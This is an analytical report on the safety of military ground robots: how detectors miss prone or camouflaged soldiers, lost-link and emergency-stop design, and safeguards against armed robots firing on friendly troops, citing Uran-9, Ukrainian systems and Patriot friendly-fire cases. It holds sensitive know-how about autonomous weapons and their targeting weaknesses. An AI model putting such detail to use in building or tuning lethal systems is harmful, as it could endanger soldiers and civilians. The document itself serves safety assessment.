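In a self-driving robot, cameras and other sensors feed a detector, usually machine-learning software that marks the people in each image. Other software tracks those people and predicts where they will go, and a path planner then steers around them or stops. This system can react much faster than an operator. With sensors that scan ten times a second, the software could wait until three scans show a person and still start braking within half a second. At 15 km/h, that cuts the stopping distance from 9 metres with an operator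 to 5, if the detector finds the soldier.

Soldiers are harder to detect than pedestrians, partly because they try not to be seen. *Gun Source and Muzzle Head Detection* (2020) reports that a detector struggled with gunmen lying flat, a position rarely shown in training images. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that even in cities, detectors miss people more often when they stand with their legs together, as people do when waiting, or when any one of their joints is hidden. A soldier in a trench with only his head and shoulders showing has most of his joints hidden. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) describes a camera that detects people by how their clothing reflects light instead of by their shape. The camera found a person in a simulated search scene whom a standard detector had missed, but camouflage that reflects light much as leaves do might defeat it.

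The most detailed test of detecting people from an off-road vehicle dates from 2017. For *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues filmed people in orchards from a tractor and a pickup truck, and labelled about 76,000 images that contained a person. Their own detector found 63% of people in typical poses, 41% in unusual poses such as lying on the ground, and 17% of those heavily obscured by branches or undergrowth. A detector that led a benchmark of city scenes found only 14% of the people in unusual poses.

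These rates probably understate how well detectors would work on a robot that only has to stop. Pezzementi and colleagues counted a detection as a miss if the box around the person fitted badly, but a robot could still brake in response to it. Detectors have also improved since 2017. On the other hand, the averages include settings that produced almost one false alarm per second, and a supply robot that braked that often would hardly move.

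A robot also takes more than one picture of each person. At the orchard cameras' 7.5 frames per second, it would take ten in 1.3 seconds. A detector that misses a prone man once will probably miss him again, because he is lying in the same position in the same grass in every picture. If it missed him in 59% of pictures, its chance of missing him in all ten would be somewhere between 0.5% and 59%. The low figure assumes the misses are independent, and the high one assumes the detector misses him either in every picture or in none. Only tests with the robot itself can narrow that range.

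Newer results suggest that the problem remains. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on STORE, a European military dataset. STORE contains 3,316 frames of people and vehicles in France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees. The best detector scored an average precision of about 30% from ground level. This measure combines missed objects with false alarms, so the score does not mean the detector missed 70% of the people. None of the detectors had been trained on military images, and Liezenga and colleagues concluded that such training is still crucial.

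The scores depended heavily on how large an object appeared. On a stricter version of the measure, every detector without extra training scored at least 58% for people who appeared large, but no detector scored above about 8% for small objects (under 32 by 32 pixels). Suppose a camera's picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, and a prone soldier facing the robot is 60 cm wide and 40 cm high. At 15 km/h, the software has to react when he is 5 metres away and takes up about 66 by 44 pixels. At 30 km/h, it has to react when he is almost 16 metres away and takes up only about 21 by 14 pixels.

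Drone cameras do not solve this problem, because they can miss people too. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) filmed one motionless person from a drone at heights of 30 to 117 metres. When the person wore earth tones, the software's 16 best guesses included them at most 7.5% of the time. The test covered only one person at one site, but a soldier who hears a drone may well stay still too. Venkat and Anjali also found that a standard detector, tuned to a target rate of false alarms in one place, exceeded that rate by 1.7 to 3.4 times in others. A brigade that moves its robots to a new sector may therefore get more needless stops, and if a crew lowers the detector's sensitivity to reduce those stops, it will miss more people.

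Smoke, dust and darkness make people harder for software to detect. In *AegisBench*, a preprint by two high-school students, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) added simulated smoke and dust to aerial search images. At the heaviest setting, the two reduced contrast about equally, but one detector found 39% of people in one and 6% in the other, so testing a detector in smoke doesn't show how well it will work in dust. On 300 real night images, the software found 2 of 759 people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that such failures give no warning, because the software's output is the same whether it missed everyone or nobody was there.

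| Test | Conditions | People missed |
|---|---|---|
| Orchards, from vehicles, 2017 | Typical poses | 37% |
| Orchards, from vehicles, 2017 | Unusual poses, such as lying down | 59% |
| Orchards, from vehicles, 2017 | Heavily obscured by vegetation | 83% |
| One field site, from a drone, 2026 | Motionless person in earth tones | 92.5% to 100% |
| Night images, from drones, 2026 | Real darkness | 99.7% |
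| STORE, from the ground, 2026 | Snow and trees | No miss rate given |

The risk from these misses depends on how often soldiers are in the robot's path. Suppose a soldier is in a supply robot's path on one run in 1,000, the software misses him 59% of the time, and the robot hits him every time the software misses him. The chance of an injury is then about 0.06% per run, far below the 1.4% limit worked out earlier for a very dangerous supply route. But if the robot walks with a squad, soldiers might cross its path ten times per trip. Even if the software misses only 5% of them, and 99% of those it misses step aside, the chance of an injury is about 0.5% per trip, more than double the 0.2% limit in the earlier squad example.

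### Stopping without recognising anyone

Lidar works in the dark, but smoke and fog scatter its laser light. Radar uses much longer waves, and *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) reports that smoke and fog have a negligible effect on it. In *AF-RLIO* (2025), a small ground robot drove through dense artificial smoke. A lidar-based method misjudged the robot's position by 12.8 metres, while one that combined lidar with radar was off by 0.55 metres. An error of 12.8 metres could send a robot through an area marked on its map as off limits.

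Radar has drawbacks too. *A Survey on Sensor Technologies for Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Liu, Yuan and Li, 2020) lists low resolution and poor concealment. Radar and lidar send out energy, so an enemy with the right receiver could use them to find the robot and the soldiers around it. Infrared cameras send out no signal and work at night, but weather affects them, and Liu and colleagues rate their accuracy as low.

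A robot can also stop for anything solid, without identifying it. *Resource and Response Aware Path Planning for Long-term Autonomy of Ground Robots* (2021) measured how well a farm robot detected people within 15 metres. It recommends a separate fail-safe system that removes the ground from the lidar data and reacts to whatever remains. Such a system works even if a soldier looks nothing like the people in the training images, and testers can check it fairly easily.

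Detecting people by lidar alone works much better on a bare track than in a meadow. Pezzementi and colleagues note that lidar alone cannot tell people from some plants that a vehicle should drive over. A robot that stops for every clump of grass will make little progress. If its makers program it to ignore anything under half a metre high, it will get through the grass but also drive over a prone soldier 40 cm high. Until a robot can tell people from plants, it should keep to cleared tracks or cross grass only where the unit knows that nobody is lying.

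A bumper that cuts the motors on contact is a last resort. If it takes 0.1 seconds to act, a robot moving at 5 km/h travels another 46 cm before stopping, which a deep, soft bumper could absorb. At 15 km/h, the robot travels another 3.3 metres and runs the soldier over.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

The best-known failure of remote control in combat involved the Uran-9, a Russian robot the size of a small tank, armed with a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun and missiles. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, told a conference in St Petersburg about its trials in Syria. Bendett (2018) summarises his report in English in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, with the caution "if true".

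Operators were meant to control the Uran-9 from up to 3 km away, but among low buildings in Syria they could do so from only 300 to 500 metres. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half. A robot that kept moving at 10 km/h during a one-minute loss of control would travel 167 metres with nobody steering it. Anisimov also reported faulty rollers and suspension springs, and warned that an operator far from the fighting might struggle to understand what was happening around the robot. btvtinfo (2019), a blog that translates the findings, adds that the operators' screens were monochrome and low-resolution.

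The evidence that the robot responded late to fire commands is weaker. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* reports six "delays" and one complete cannon failure, but the Russian word for a delay also means a stoppage in a gun, so the delays may have been ordinary jams. Overt Defense's *Russia’s Killer UGV “Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks”* (2019) describes "significant delays" after fire commands, citing what a Spanish analyst presented as an internal report by the arms company BAE Systems. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2019) reports delays of up to a minute and commands that the robot did not seem to respond to. Anisimov's findings are more credible, since he had little reason to embarrass his own ministry.

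A Russian industry source gave a different account, claiming that the robot had performed well in Syria but that work was under way to improve its range and response time (C4Defence, *Russia’s Uran-9 to be upgraded*, 2018). The Russian military still adopted it, according to *Russia’s Robot Tank Sucks, But Its Military Is Adopting It Anyway* (Keller, 2019).

### Longer routes, and new ways to lose the link

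Control links now reach much further than the Uran-9's did. War on the Rocks reports that many early Ukrainian robots had a control range of 2 to 5 km, while supply and evacuation routes now run 15 to 20 km or more. A mission can therefore need hours of unbroken control. In March 2026 a Bizon robot took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk, about 12 km each way. It briefly lost its link after a drone hit it, but the soldier survived.

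Units switch between radio, Starlink satellite terminals, fibre-optic cable and relays on aerial drones, all of which can fail. Hills and buildings block radio, and a relay drone has to land when its battery runs low. Radio jamming cannot affect a fibre-optic cable, but a shell splinter or the robot's own tracks can cut it.

A satellite link avoids the hills but depends on a network that the army does not control. In July 2025 a software fault took Starlink down along the whole front for almost two and a half hours, according to a Ukrainian commander in Mediafax's *Pana de rețea globală a Starlink a afectat comunicațiile militare ucrainene*. In October 2026 terminals on the military version of the service began to lose their signal above 160 km/h, without warning, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026) reports. The limit disappeared after about a week, but Сега's *Мъск пак ограничи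 Starshield за Украйна* reports that it was back in November. Ground robots do not drive at 160 km/h, so the limit does not affect them, but it shows that someone outside the army can change the link overnight.

Russia also jams Starlink. A Ukrainian defence ministry adviser quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia using electronic warfare against Starlink satellite communications* describes a trailer-mounted system that can disrupt service over as much as 20 square kilometres. According to an assessment reported in Antena 3's *Rusia încearcă să "orbească” sateliții Starlink din Ucraina*, the system can disrupt only one satellite at a time, which limits its effect because several satellites may cover the same terminal.

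An outage or jamming can cut off every robot in a sector at once. A unit that relies on a second robot to rescue the first may then lose control of both, so at least one should have a different kind of link.

### Heartbeats and time-outs

A robot needs a way to detect that it has lost its link to the control station. The station usually sends a short signal, called a heartbeat, several times a second. Each heartbeat restarts a countdown on the robot. If the countdown reaches zero, the robot begins its lost-link behaviour.

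The countdown, or time-out, adds to the stopping distance. With a time-out of 2 seconds, a robot at 15 km/h covers 8.3 metres before it reacts and 2.9 more while it brakes. A shorter time-out reduces this distance but causes more needless stops. If the station sends ten heartbeats a second and a poor link loses 30% of them at random, a half-second time-out stops the robot after five losses in a row, which happens about once a minute. A one-second time-out stops it after ten in a row, which happens about once every seven hours. The extra half-second adds only 2.1 metres at 15 km/h. Real losses tend to come in clusters, behind a hill for example, so crews would have to choose the setting from tests on their own routes.

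A heartbeat shows only that signals are getting through. The video may still have frozen, or the operator may have turned away from the screen. The station can stop sending heartbeats when the latest picture is more than half a second old, and a dead man's switch can stop the robot when the operator lets go.

### Who nearby can stop the robot

An emergency stop cuts power to the drive motors and applies the brakes. It should have its own wiring, because a stop command that goes through the main computer won't work if that computer has crashed. If the brakes are held shut by springs and held open by electricity, they will also engage when the power fails. Soldiers then need a way to release them by hand, or they won't be able to push a disabled robot to cover.

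The operator can order a stop only while the link works. A soldier beside the robot may be able to press a stop button on its hull, but he has to get within arm's reach of a moving machine to do it. This is feasible at walking pace, but at 15 km/h a soldier in body armour may not be able to catch up.

A squad leader could carry a wireless stop switch instead. If the switch works by sending a stop signal, a jammer can block it. It is safer for anyone in front of the robot if the switch sends a steady signal and the robot stops when that signal ends, because jamming or a flat battery will then stop the robot too. However, the steady signal could reveal the squad's position. Short-range, low-power switches would reduce that danger, and the squad would only need to turn them on when the robot was close.

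Whichever switch they use, releasing it should not set the robot moving again. A soldier may be kneeling in front of the tracks to see what went wrong, so the operator should restart the robot only after someone there confirms that everyone is clear. Stopping the tracks does not make a gun safe, so the gun needs a separate control.

### Stop, wait, turn back or carry on

A robot that stops near the front may leave a casualty in view of enemy drones, or a squad waiting in the open beside the machine that carries its ammunition. Stopping a machine is usually safe in a factory, because the worker beside it can walk away. The four common ways robots respond to losing their control link endanger friendly soldiers differently.

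| Behaviour | Where it works best | Main danger to friendly soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Stop until someone restarts it | People are loading, unloading or walking beside it | It strands a casualty, or a crew has to fetch it |
| Wait, and resume when the link returns | Short dropouts on an empty route | It moves off while someone is checking it |
| Turn back | The way it came is mapped and clear | It meets soldiers who are following in its tracks |
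| Carry on | It is close to its destination, on a mapped route | It reaches people who do not know that nobody is steering |

Turning back and carrying on both require the robot to drive itself. Otherwise it can only stop, wait, or blindly repeat its last command, which is the worst option near soldiers. Even a self-driving robot may have trouble retracing its route if the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation. It may see less well behind than ahead, so it should turn round rather than reverse if there is room.

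When a robot carrying a casualty loses its link, whether it is safer to wait or move depends on how long the link will be down, which nobody on the spot knows. Suppose that sitting still in the open adds a 1% risk of death per minute, and that letting the robot drive itself adds a one-time 2% risk of an accident. Waiting is then safer only if the link returns within two minutes.

A reasonable rule is to wait for two minutes and then move. At worst, the link comes back just after the robot sets off, and the casualty has faced a total risk of about 4%, twice that of the best choice. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem. A beginner who does not know how often she will ski can rent until she has spent the price of a pair of skis and then buy them, and she will never spend more than about twice what the best choice would have cost. Seventeen of the Uran-9's 19 dropouts ended within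 a minute, so a robot following this rule would not have moved. The other two lasted up to an hour and a half, so waiting them out would have been a very bad choice.

The two-minute figure depends on the assumed risks, which change with the situation. If soldiers are unloading the robot, letting it drive itself might carry a 10% risk of hurting someone, while waiting does them little harm because they can take cover without it, so it should stay where it is. The operator therefore needs to change the setting before each stage at which the link might fail. At the loading point and the dugout, the robot should stop, and on the open road it should wait and then turn back. A robot that has already lost its link cannot receive a new setting, so it is safer to program the changes into the route beforehand and tell the soldiers at both ends what they are.

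## Keeping a robot's gun from firing on friendly soldiers

A robot can still shoot after it stops driving, and its gun can hit soldiers who are much too far away to be run over. Soldiers cannot always stay clear of the gun, because infantry who advance under its covering fire have to go in front of it.

### From seeing a person to firing

Before a gun fires at a person, someone or something has to detect him, work out which side he is on, decide to shoot him, aim, check that nobody else is in the way and pull the trigger. The three armed uses divide these steps differently between people and software.

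| Step | Aimed by a human | Software finds or tracks, a human approves | Chooses its own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a person | Operator, on video | Software, which alerts the operator | Software |
| Work out his side | Operator | Operator | Software, or nobody |
| Decide to engage | Operator | Operator | Software, within limits that people set earlier |
| Aim | Operator, often with a ballistic computer | Software | Software |
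| Check the line of fire | Operator | Operator | Software |
| Fire | Operator | Operator | Software |

An assessor can tell the last two columns apart by asking what happens if the operator does nothing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both modes in the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

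Makar, who commands a ground-robot company in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, gives the clearest account of a turret that tracks targets automatically but leaves firing to a human. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026), he says his crews set a sector, which the turret then sweeps automatically. When the software detects movement or a heat signature, it starts tracking and alerts the operator. According to the article, a human controls the firing to avoid friendly fire. Makar's account is better evidence than a brochure of software now finding and tracking targets in combat, because he uses these machines.

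His description of a grenade-launcher turret is harder to place. He says a crew can input the boundaries of a wood, and the turret will then "independently engage targets" if infantry are moving inside, zigzagging its fire across the area. This could mean that the operator orders the fire and the software spreads the grenades over the area. It could also mean that the turret fires at whatever moves and nobody checks whose side the infantry are on, which would put it in the last column. A Ukrainian patrol that took a wrong turn into the wood would then have no protection. An assessor should ask the maker which it is.

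DevDroid, the maker of the Droid TW 12.7, plans to build a robot that would belong in the last column. DroneXL (2026) reports that the firm eventually wants a robot that drives to a position, engages enemy soldiers if they advance and returns to base by itself.

### What the makers claim and what anyone has tested

Descriptions of DevDroid's software differ on whether it can recognise an enemy or only a person. StrategyPage's *Ukraine Creates a Killer Robot* (2023) claims the software can tell whether a soldier is Ukrainian or Russian. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Droid TW* says the robot has "enemy personnel recognition", and BGR describes a mode for identifying enemy soldiers.

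The firm's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi, claims less in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*. He describes one mode that alerts the operator to any movement and another that detects people. He gives ranges of up to 1,000 metres for the daytime camera and 600 to 700 metres for the thermal one. He has a commercial reason to say that his product can pick out Russians, so his more modest description is probably the accurate one. A person detector would flag a Ukrainian rifleman as readily as a Russian one.

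None of these accounts gives an error rate. The ministry says it approved the Droid TW in December 2024 after rigorous trials, but its description includes no results. The most useful published test is a live-fire trial that the 3rd Assault Brigade ran with the Snake Island Institute, in which only five of 13 manufacturers passed. The trial shows that armies can't rely on manufacturers' claims alone, but Ukrainska Pravda does not report whether the robots could tell friendly soldiers from enemies.

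Live-fire trials usually test whether a robot can hit targets that all represent enemies. At Fort Benning, Georgia, in October 2013, robots from four American manufacturers fired machine guns at pop-up targets 150 metres away, according to Communications of the ACM. The trial was meant to find out whether armed robots could support soldiers on foot. Testing the danger to those soldiers would have required some targets that represented friendly troops.

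Success against aircraft is also weak evidence that a robot's gun can distinguish friendly soldiers from enemies. UA.News' *Ukrainian ground robot Droid shot down a Russian FPV drone* reports that a Droid with a lighter machine gun used automatic tracking to destroy an attacking drone. Ukraine has also installed twelve fixed gun turrets that use AI to aim at jet-powered drones. In the Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*, an air force spokesperson claims that AI "has eliminated human error." Even if it has, tracking a fast aircraft is very different from deciding whether a man in a muddy jacket is Russian.

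Robert Testa, the engineer at Picatinny Arsenal, told Mobility Engineering Tech more than a decade ago that his team could easily make a remote weapon aim and fire by itself, but that the sensors and processors of the time would give "little or no assurance to what was engaged." Sensors and processors have improved greatly since, but only tests could provide that assurance. No maker of a current armed ground robot appears to have published any tests that involve friendly soldiers.

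### Why a good classifier can still pick out friends

Suppose a maker produced software that could tell the sides apart, and a test showed that it flagged 95% of enemies and wrongly flagged 2% of friends. The share of flagged people who are friends would still depend on how many of each are present. It would be about 2% only if about half the people in view were enemies.

Even if the software's error rates stay the same, more of the people it flags as enemies will be friends when friends make up more of the people in view. Suppose it flags 95% of enemies and 2% of friends. With 500 enemies and 500 friends in view, it flags 475 enemies and 10 friends, so about 2% of those flagged are friends. With 100 enemies and 900 friends, it flags 95 enemies and 18 friends, so about 16% are friends.

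If e is the share of people in view who are enemies, the share of flags that fall on friends is

0.02(1 − e) / [0.02(1 − e) + 0.95e]

| Enemies among 1,000 people in view | Enemies flagged | Friends flagged | Share of flags that are friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 940.5 | 0.2 | 0.02% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 16% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

A robot that holds a position alone, as the Droid did for 45 days, is near the top of the table. Its operator was about 10 km away, and a corps spokesperson said the robot disrupted every attempted breakthrough (Washington Technology, *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault*, 2026). If 99% of the people who came into view there were Russian, then even with software that flagged every friend, only about 1% of the flags would have been friends, so the operation could hardly have revealed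 that fault.

A robot that patrols with a squad is near the bottom of the table because its cameras mostly see the squad. If the software checks each of nine soldiers once a minute for an hour, it makes 540 checks and produces about 11 wrong flags. The average is the same whether those flags are spread across the squad or nearly all fall on one man in an unusual poncho, though the risk to him is much greater in the second case.

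Human approval reduces the danger, but how much depends on what the software can do. Suppose the operator approves fire on 90% of the enemies he is shown and, by mistake, on 5% of the friends. If one person in ten is an enemy, software that can tell the sides apart shows him 95 enemies and 18 friends. He approves fire on about 86 enemies and one friend, so friends make up about 1% of those the gun fires on.

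A person detector that flags 95% of everyone presents the operator with the same 95 enemies and 855 friends. With the same error rates, he approves fire on about 86 enemies and 43 friends, so a third of the targets are on his own side. The 5% rate at which he mistakes friends for enemies is invented. It is surely too high for a squad walking beside the robot in daylight, but it may not be for grey figures on a thermal camera 600 metres away. Because a person detector doesn't distinguish friends from enemies, protecting friends is left entirely to the operator.

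Makers can also set the software to flag people only when it is more certain. If it then wrongly flagged 0.1% of friends and correctly flagged 70% of enemies, and one person in ten was an enemy, friends would make up about 1.3% of the people flagged, compared with 16% before. But the software would miss 30% of the enemies, any of whom might shoot the squad. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of wrong flags was below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 checks of friendly soldiers without a mistake, and 3,000 pictures of the same ten men would not be enough.

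### Arming the gun and limiting where it points

Software and operators will both misidentify some people, so the gun needs safeguards that do not depend on identification. The simplest is to require one command to arm the gun and another to fire it. According to Ukrainska Pravda, Ukrainian engineers usually add an electric trigger to an otherwise unmodified machine gun. A switch that cuts power to the trigger will therefore block a false signal to fire.

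Disarming the gun doesn't unload it. An M2 Browning keeps a round in the chamber between bursts, and a hot enough barrel can set that round off. Soldiers may have to handle the gun while it is hot and loaded, because clearing a jam usually takes a person. Some Ukrainian robots now have remote reloading systems, which should reduce how often soldiers have to approach the gun. When they do, they need to know that a gun the operator has disarmed may still be loaded, and to approach it from behind.

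Another safeguard limits the arc through which the turret can fire. Suppose the squad is 30 degrees to the left of the permitted arc, and the turret swings towards it from the edge of the arc, without a command, at 60 degrees a second. It reaches the squad's bearing in half a second. An operator needs 1.3 seconds to stop it, given the same video, reaction and command delays as in the driving example, and by then it has turned 78 degrees. If the gun fires ten rounds a second during the swing, about five rounds go into the empty 30 degrees and about eight go on the squad's bearing or beyond it.

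An automatic limiter is much faster. If it checks the turret's angle 20 times a second, the turret can turn 3 degrees between checks. If the motor brakes at 300 degrees per second squared, the turret turns 6 more degrees before it stops. A 30-degree margin is then plenty, if the angle the limiter reads is correct. The fault tree of a turning turret showed that an error shared by the aiming software and the limiter would defeat both.

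A steel stop works even when the electronics fail, but it is fixed to the robot's hull. If the robot turns 40 degrees to get round a crater, the gun's permitted arc of fire turns with it and may now include the squad. Moving a turret to a different robot can also put the stops in the wrong place. *Defence Forces test strike UGVs equipped with two Kalashnikov assault rifles*, a 2026 report on Censor.NET, describes a turret that crews can mount on other wheeled and tracked robots.

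Wide margins are also hard to keep in an attack. To stay 30 degrees away from the line of fire, a soldier 100 metres in front of the gun has to be 58 metres to one side of that line. A unit in a narrow strip of trees cannot do that, so the gun has to stop firing before the infantry get there.

Recoil can also move the robot. Ukrainska Pravda reports that grenade launchers can destabilise light robots, and Makar says that no launcher module on the market is stabilised well enough to fire on the move. A unit would therefore lose little by banning grenade fire while the robot is driving.

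### Zones on a map and soldiers who move

A no-fire zone limits where the gun can fire, as a permitted arc does, but it is fixed to the ground instead of the robot's hull. The software compares the gun's aim with a map and blocks the trigger if the shot would enter the zone. To do this, it needs the robot's position and heading. At 500 metres, a heading error of 5 degrees moves the point of impact 44 metres to the side, far enough for a shot aimed at the enemy's trench to hit the next one.

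The robots that fire grenades over trees depend most on these measurements, because their operators cannot see the target directly. Ukrainska Pravda describes a set of four or five sensors, including compasses, gyroscopes and satellite-navigation antennas, and says the system switches to other methods when it detects jamming. An undetected gradual drift would be more dangerous than a complete loss of signal. Testers should introduce small, slow errors on purpose and check whether the trigger locks.

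Soldiers on the move need zones that move with them. Each soldier or squad can carry a radio that reports its position, and the software keeps the gun off the area around the last report. The zone needs a radius of

R = e + v·t

where e is the error in the reported position, v is how fast the soldier can move and t is the age of the report. The table assumes an error of 10 metres.

| Age of the report | Walking at 1.5 m/s | Running at 3 m/s |
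|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 18 m | 25 m |
| 1 minute | 100 m | 190 m |
| 10 minutes | 910 m | 1,810 m |

According to the ministry, the Droid's gun has a range of up to 1 km. If a walking soldier last reported his position ten minutes ago, the no-fire zone around him covers most of the ground the gun could hit, so the robot can hardly fire. A crew under attack would be strongly tempted to switch the zone off. If the designers keep the zone small so that the gun stays useful, a soldier can walk out of it in under a minute.

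A map of friendly radios also does not show soldiers whose batteries are flat or whose signals the enemy is jamming, and some soldiers may switch off their radios for fear of being traced. Friendly soldiers may therefore be in an area that looks empty on the map. Ukraine seems some way from having such a system for its robots. Gurni, a Ukrainian soldier interviewed in *Are Robots Replacing Soldiers in Ukraine War?*, expects a single framework with friend-or-foe recognition for all robots and drones only "in the fairly distant future."

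### What a human approves

The last safeguard is a person who approves each shot. How well this protects friendly soldiers depends on what that person can see. Suppose the robot's camera has a 5-degree field of view and produces an image 1,920 pixels wide. At 1,000 metres, a soldier half a metre wide takes up 11 pixels, and a 10 cm armband takes up about two. Soldiers in Ukraine often wear coloured tape to show which side they are on, but two pixels may not be enough to tell one colour from another. A thermal camera doesn't show the tape's colour.

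Software can find targets that are too far away for an operator to recognise. Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (2026), a report on AI in the Ukrainian forces, includes praise for software that puts a box around a target a kilometre away that the user might not even see. This helps in finding an enemy, but if the operator sees only a box, his approval merely repeats the software's judgement. A sensible rule would forbid fire at any range where trials show that operators cannot tell friends from enemies, even if the gun and the software reach further. Operators may also approve fire too readily when they can see the target clearly.

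The scene can change between the approval and the shot. A running soldier covers about 4 metres in 1.3 seconds, enough to move from behind a wall into the line of fire. The risk grows the longer an approval lasts. If an operator approves one burst, he has to look again before the next. If he approves a target and the software keeps firing until it falls, he may not see who comes near it. If he approves a whole zone, he is approving fire in advance on whoever walks into it.

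When a robot loses its link to the operator, no human can control its gun. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, quoted in Communications of the ACM, says a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The weapon could still keep firing at a target the operator chose earlier, even though a friendly soldier may have reached it since. Near infantry, it is safer for the gun to stop firing and disarm as soon as the link drops.

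Robots and infantry worked this closely in one Ukrainian assault. Makar says his unit sent an evacuation robot, a robot with an Mk 19 grenade launcher and two explosive robots carrying MON-90 mines, which throw fragments in one direction. One mine robot blew up the enemy position before the assault. The other crossed the field parallel to the infantry and attacked on command, while the grenade launcher fired its full load to cover the men as they moved in. Artillery killed one soldier, and Makar mentions no injury from the robots. This is a single account by the man who planned the assault, but it is far more relevant to an assessor than weeks of fire from an isolated position. Directional mines also have a line of fire, and if the second mine robot had turned towards the infantry before it exploded, it could have killed several of them.

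### Patriot missiles in 2003

The closest fatal precedents involve older weapons that were not mobile robots. Patriot launchers, which fire at missiles and aircraft from prepared sites, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew.

The first was a British Tornado on 22 March. The Patriot's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in what they took to be self-defence. A Patriot normally identifies friendly aircraft by exchanging coded signals with them, as MIT Technology Review explains. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder, the device on the Tornado that answers those signals, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticised the whole identification system, finding that it had performed "very poorly" and that many training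 exercises had already shown this. A soldier whose position radio has failed would be in much the same danger as the Tornado's crew.

Commanders then added an arming step. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that they kept launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody had taken a second look. Interference between radars later produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But his batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Its missile found no ballistic missile, picked up a US Navy F-18 with its own radar and destroyed the plane.

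Arming and firing were separate commands, but the software had already stored a command to fire, so arming the launcher was enough to fire it. A ground robot could fail the same way if it stored a fire command while disarmed. Designers can prevent this by having the software delete any stored fire command when somebody arms the gun and require a new one afterwards.

The Patriot's record also shows that when nearly everything in view is friendly, even a very rare mistake can account for a large share of the shots. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. That is an error rate of about one in 20,000, far better than the 2% in the earlier example. But Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, so two of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts, or 18%, hit friends. The causes were more complicated than a wrong label, especially for the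 F-18, but the same arithmetic applies.

The Defense Science Board recommended more control by operators, better data sharing and safe corridors for returning aircraft. A brigade could easily copy the corridors by barring robots from firing into fixed lanes for returning patrols. SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work* reports that Congress asked the Army for test results to verify the fixes.

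### The South African gun in 2007

In October 2007, a 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during an exercise at the South African army's Lohatla training area and killed nine soldiers at the firing position. The towed, twin-barrelled gun was one of five guns in the position, and its mounting could turn through a full circle.

The cause is disputed. The official inquiry blamed an undetected mechanical failure, while some early reports suspected the gun's computerised controls. Accounts that describe a robot turning on its makers therefore go well beyond the evidence. For an assessor, the dispute matters less than the fact that, in either case, a loaded gun was able to point at its own side and fire. At its full rate, the gun's two barrels together fire about 18 shells a second, so somebody who reacted in 0.8 seconds would have been too late to stop the first 15.

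A software limiter would not have helped against a broken part, and it might have failed along with the computer. A separate steel stop could have protected the soldiers in both cases, if it was strong enough to hold the moving mount. Keeping people out of every direction the gun could physically turn would have been safer still. That is possible on a training range, but not for a squad that has to fight beside a robot.

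### Machines and frightened soldiers

People also shoot their own side. A soldier who hears movement at night may fire before he knows who is there, because waiting could kill him. A third incident in 2003 involved a human mistake, when a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that looked like an enemy missile site. Software might make such mistakes less often, since it does not panic or tire. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* argues that automatic target recognition on uncrewed systems reduces human limitations and lets the systems lock on to targets up to 2 km away.

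A remote-controlled gun already offers much of this advantage without software to identify anybody. Its operator, several kilometres away, is not in danger from the figure on his screen, so he can wait for a better view, ask the squad leader by radio where his men are, or let the enemy fire first and risk only the robot. But he sees less than a soldier on the spot, who may recognise a friend by his walk or voice.

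There is very little evidence that software can tell friends from enemies better than soldiers do. Even the best detector in the STORE tests scored poorly from ground level, and it only had to find people and vehicles, not identify which side they were on. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that drones with machine vision still needed people to distinguish targets. Software may well have improved since, but no public test appears to have compared an armed ground robot's judgments with those of human soldiers on the same scenes.

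Such a test would not be hard to run. Soldiers and software could watch the same staged scenes, with one enemy for every nine friends, some of them lying down, half hidden or carrying captured rifles. Testers would compare how many friends each mistook for enemies when both found the same share of real enemies. They should also check whether the software keeps making the same mistake. When a nervous soldier misjudges a shape, the soldier beside him may still judge it correctly, but robots running the same software would probably all misjudge it.

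Good results would support using the software to hold fire before using it to open fire. If an operator wrongly approves firing on 5% of friendly soldiers, the software misclassifies 2% of them as enemies, and the gun fires only when the operator approves and the software classifies the target as an enemy, the rate of wrongly firing on friendly soldiers falls to 0.1% if the errors are independent. At worst it is 2%, if the operator also approves firing on every friendly soldier the software misclassifies. However, the gun will sometimes not fire when the squad needs it, because the software has misclassified an enemy as a friend.

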